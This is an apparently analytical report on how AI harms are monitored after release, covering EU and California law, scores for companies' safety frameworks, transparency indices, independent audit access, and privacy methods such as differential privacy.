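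The EU's ban on AI tools for undressing people, which applies from 2 December 2026 under the same amendment, comes closest to requiring providers to measure how often a general-purpose product does harm. It also covers tools built for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. According to the Official Journal text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such images. Demonstrating a reduction takes at least two measurements, but the ban sets no maximum rate and doesn't require the provider to publish the rate it measures. It also covers only realistic images that expose intimate parts or show sexual activity, so it would miss many of the bikini pictures that researchers counted on X.

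California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, relies largely on developers' own promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers a reason to promise little, or to promise vaguely. From 2027, the state must also publish an annual anonymised summary of the incidents it receives. That will be useful, but the law's definition of a critical safety incident covers only extreme events, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone.

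Memorandum M-25-21 applies to AI that serves as a main basis for government decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Unusually, it gives the duty to monitor to the organisation that uses the system, which is often best placed to see the effects. Agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of what they use AI for, but the inventory does not include how often the AI goes wrong.

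### What developers promise to do about risks found after release

These laws rely on developers' safety frameworks, so the frameworks' contents matter. Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, where 0 means it doesn't mention the subject and 100 means it meets the highest possible standard. A commitment that says "we will" scores higher than one that says "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas, but have different weights within each area. Two researchers did the initial scoring, one for three areas and the other for the fourth, and two more checked for consistency.

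Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores were likely because the criteria describe an ideal that no AI company has reached. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would get only 54%.

The scores for monitoring after release are among the more worrying.

| Commitment | Best score | Weak scores |
|---|---|---|
| Test models at set intervals | Anthropic, 100% | 7 of 12 companies at 10% or below |
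| Check that safeguards still work | Anthropic and OpenAI, 43% | 6 of 12 at 10% or below |
| Look for new kinds of risk | Meta and Cohere, 50% | 9 of 12 at 10% or below |
| Add new risks to the company's risk models | Meta, 75% | 10 of 12 at 10% or below |

Meta's commitment to add new risks applies only when a model could carry out an entire threat scenario from start to finish. The frameworks also focus on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks, so a rise in flattery or in false answers about the news would mostly fall outside them, however many people it affected.

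No company scored above 10% for setting a numerical threshold for how well its safeguards against misuse must work, for example that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts may succeed. This is a serious gap for monitoring because every alarm rule needs a threshold, and a company that hasn't chosen one beforehand can decide after seeing the results that they are acceptable.

These scores measure companies' documents rather than their conduct. A company may monitor carefully without promising to, or break its promises, as when xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had led people to expect. Some of the judgements are debatable. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, but two other assessments that count research and published test results put Google DeepMind well ahead. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

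Companies also change their frameworks, sometimes for the worse. Google DeepMind's second version listed the evidence it would use after release, including attempts at misuse and continued testing. The third version refers only to "post-market monitoring". The company also changed its statement that it "will" update the argument for a model's safety to "may". Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the scoring had closed, so its 34% score applies to the old version. The new version removed its promise to pause development even if competitors don't, but Anthropic published its reasons at length, so outsiders can judge them.

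### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, measures how much AI companies publish about 100 topics, including the data and computing power behind a model, its risks, and how people use it after release. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Wan and colleagues reported in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that companies were especially secretive about the use and effects of their models after release.

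The 2025 edition added questions on usage data and monitoring, where disclosure is poor, and included xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time, so the fall from 58 to 40 doesn't mean that the same companies disclosed a third less. Separating these effects would require scoring the 2024 companies on the 2024 questions in both years. The low score in 2025 is better evidence of poor disclosure than the fall is. IBM scored 95 in the same edition, so a high score is possible, although a company with many business customers and no hugely popular chatbot may find openness easier. The index also measures only disclosure, so a company that reported a high harm rate would score better than one that kept a low rate secret.

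### The case for outside access

When disclosure is voluntary, the developer chooses which harms to count, which model grades them and whether to publish the results. OpenAI's figures are the most detailed available, but nobody outside the company can check them. When OpenAI skipped the comparison with real use for GPT-5.5, outsiders couldn't make it themselves.

Stein and Dunlop note that independent investigation of transport accidents has sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries. They also note that incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow. Access to monitoring results is therefore probably most useful where someone has the power and money to act on them.

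Researchers disagree about how much access outsiders need. An assessor who can only send prompts and read replies can still find a lot, as the audits of chatbots and the news show. But Ziosi and colleagues cite studies suggesting that such tests miss risks, and argue that reliable interpretation may require data on training and use, or even access to the model's internal workings. For tracking a harm rate, a random sample of real conversations matters more than the internal workings, but it is also what companies have the strongest reasons to withhold.

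Outside assessors who have access may still lack independence. According to research reviewed by Ziosi and colleagues, in many audits described as external, the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication. None of the 12 companies promises in its framework to let outside evaluators report without interference. Proposed remedies include paying for audits from a common fund, having a regulator assign auditors in rotation, and giving auditors a legal right to publish criticism. Few people have the skills and computing power for this work, so rotation might not change much at first.

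### Reasons to keep the data closed

Privacy is the most serious objection, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics. Stein and Dunlop, who favour more monitoring, warn that government scanning of chats would limit political freedom, and compare it to the much-criticised proposals to scan private WhatsApp messages. Removing names may not be enough to protect users. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that times and details of activity can reveal who a user is. They add that companies can't lawfully share some logs without users' consent, and may have promised business customers not to share theirs.

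Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding data. Competitors would be interested in a list of which businesses use which model, but companies in other fields give similar data to governments. Stein and Dunlop cite UK credit card companies, which regularly send anonymised payment records to the national statistics office for publication. A monthly harm rate reveals much less than a customer list, though it could embarrass the company, which may be its main concern.

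The security risk of giving outsiders access depends on what they would see. A copy of a model could be stolen, and a list of jailbreaks that still work would help criminals, but the overall share of harmful replies would help them very little. Assessors have a concern too, since a developer that sees their test questions could train its next model to pass them. Ziosi and colleagues call protecting both sides "mutual privacy" and say it remains largely unexplored.

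### Possible compromises

Public datasets avoid most of these problems because the users have agreed to share their conversations. But WildChat, the best known, is too old and covers too small a share of use to measure this month's harm rate.

Another option is to let vetted researchers analyse private conversations under supervision, in a secure environment on the company's premises, and take away only the totals. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms. Stein and Dunlop want regulators to make AI companies provide similar access. They also mention arguments for monitoring use only at businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries, where fewer private conversations are at stake. This limit would protect privacy, but it would leave out people who confide in chatbots, and some of the worst known harms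 have happened to them.

The least intrusive compromise is for companies to publish aggregate rates. A total can occasionally give someone away, for instance when a group has only three members, which is why Clio discards small groups. Differential privacy, a method that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, handles this by adding a random number to each count. In its simplest form, if each person can change the count by at most one, the chance that the random number exceeds t in either direction is

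P(|noise| > t) = e^(−εt)

where a smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. With ε at 1, the noise is within 3 of zero about 95% of the time. Suppose a developer finds 60 harmful conversations in a random sample. Chance alone already makes that figure uncertain by about 15 in either direction, so the noise hardly matters. If the developer finds only two, the noise could hide them completely. Privacy is therefore a poor reason for withholding the rates of fairly common harms, and a better one for very rare harms.

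The accuracy of a published rate depends on the company's grader, but outsiders could test the grader without reading anyone's chats. An auditor could write 200 harmful conversations, mix them with harmless ones and have the company run its grader on all of them. If the grader flagged 180 of the 200, its sensitivity on such cases would be between about 85% and 93%. The auditor would have to write new conversations for each test so the company couldn't tune the grader to them. Invented conversations may also be easier to recognise than real ones, so the test could overstate the grader's sensitivity.
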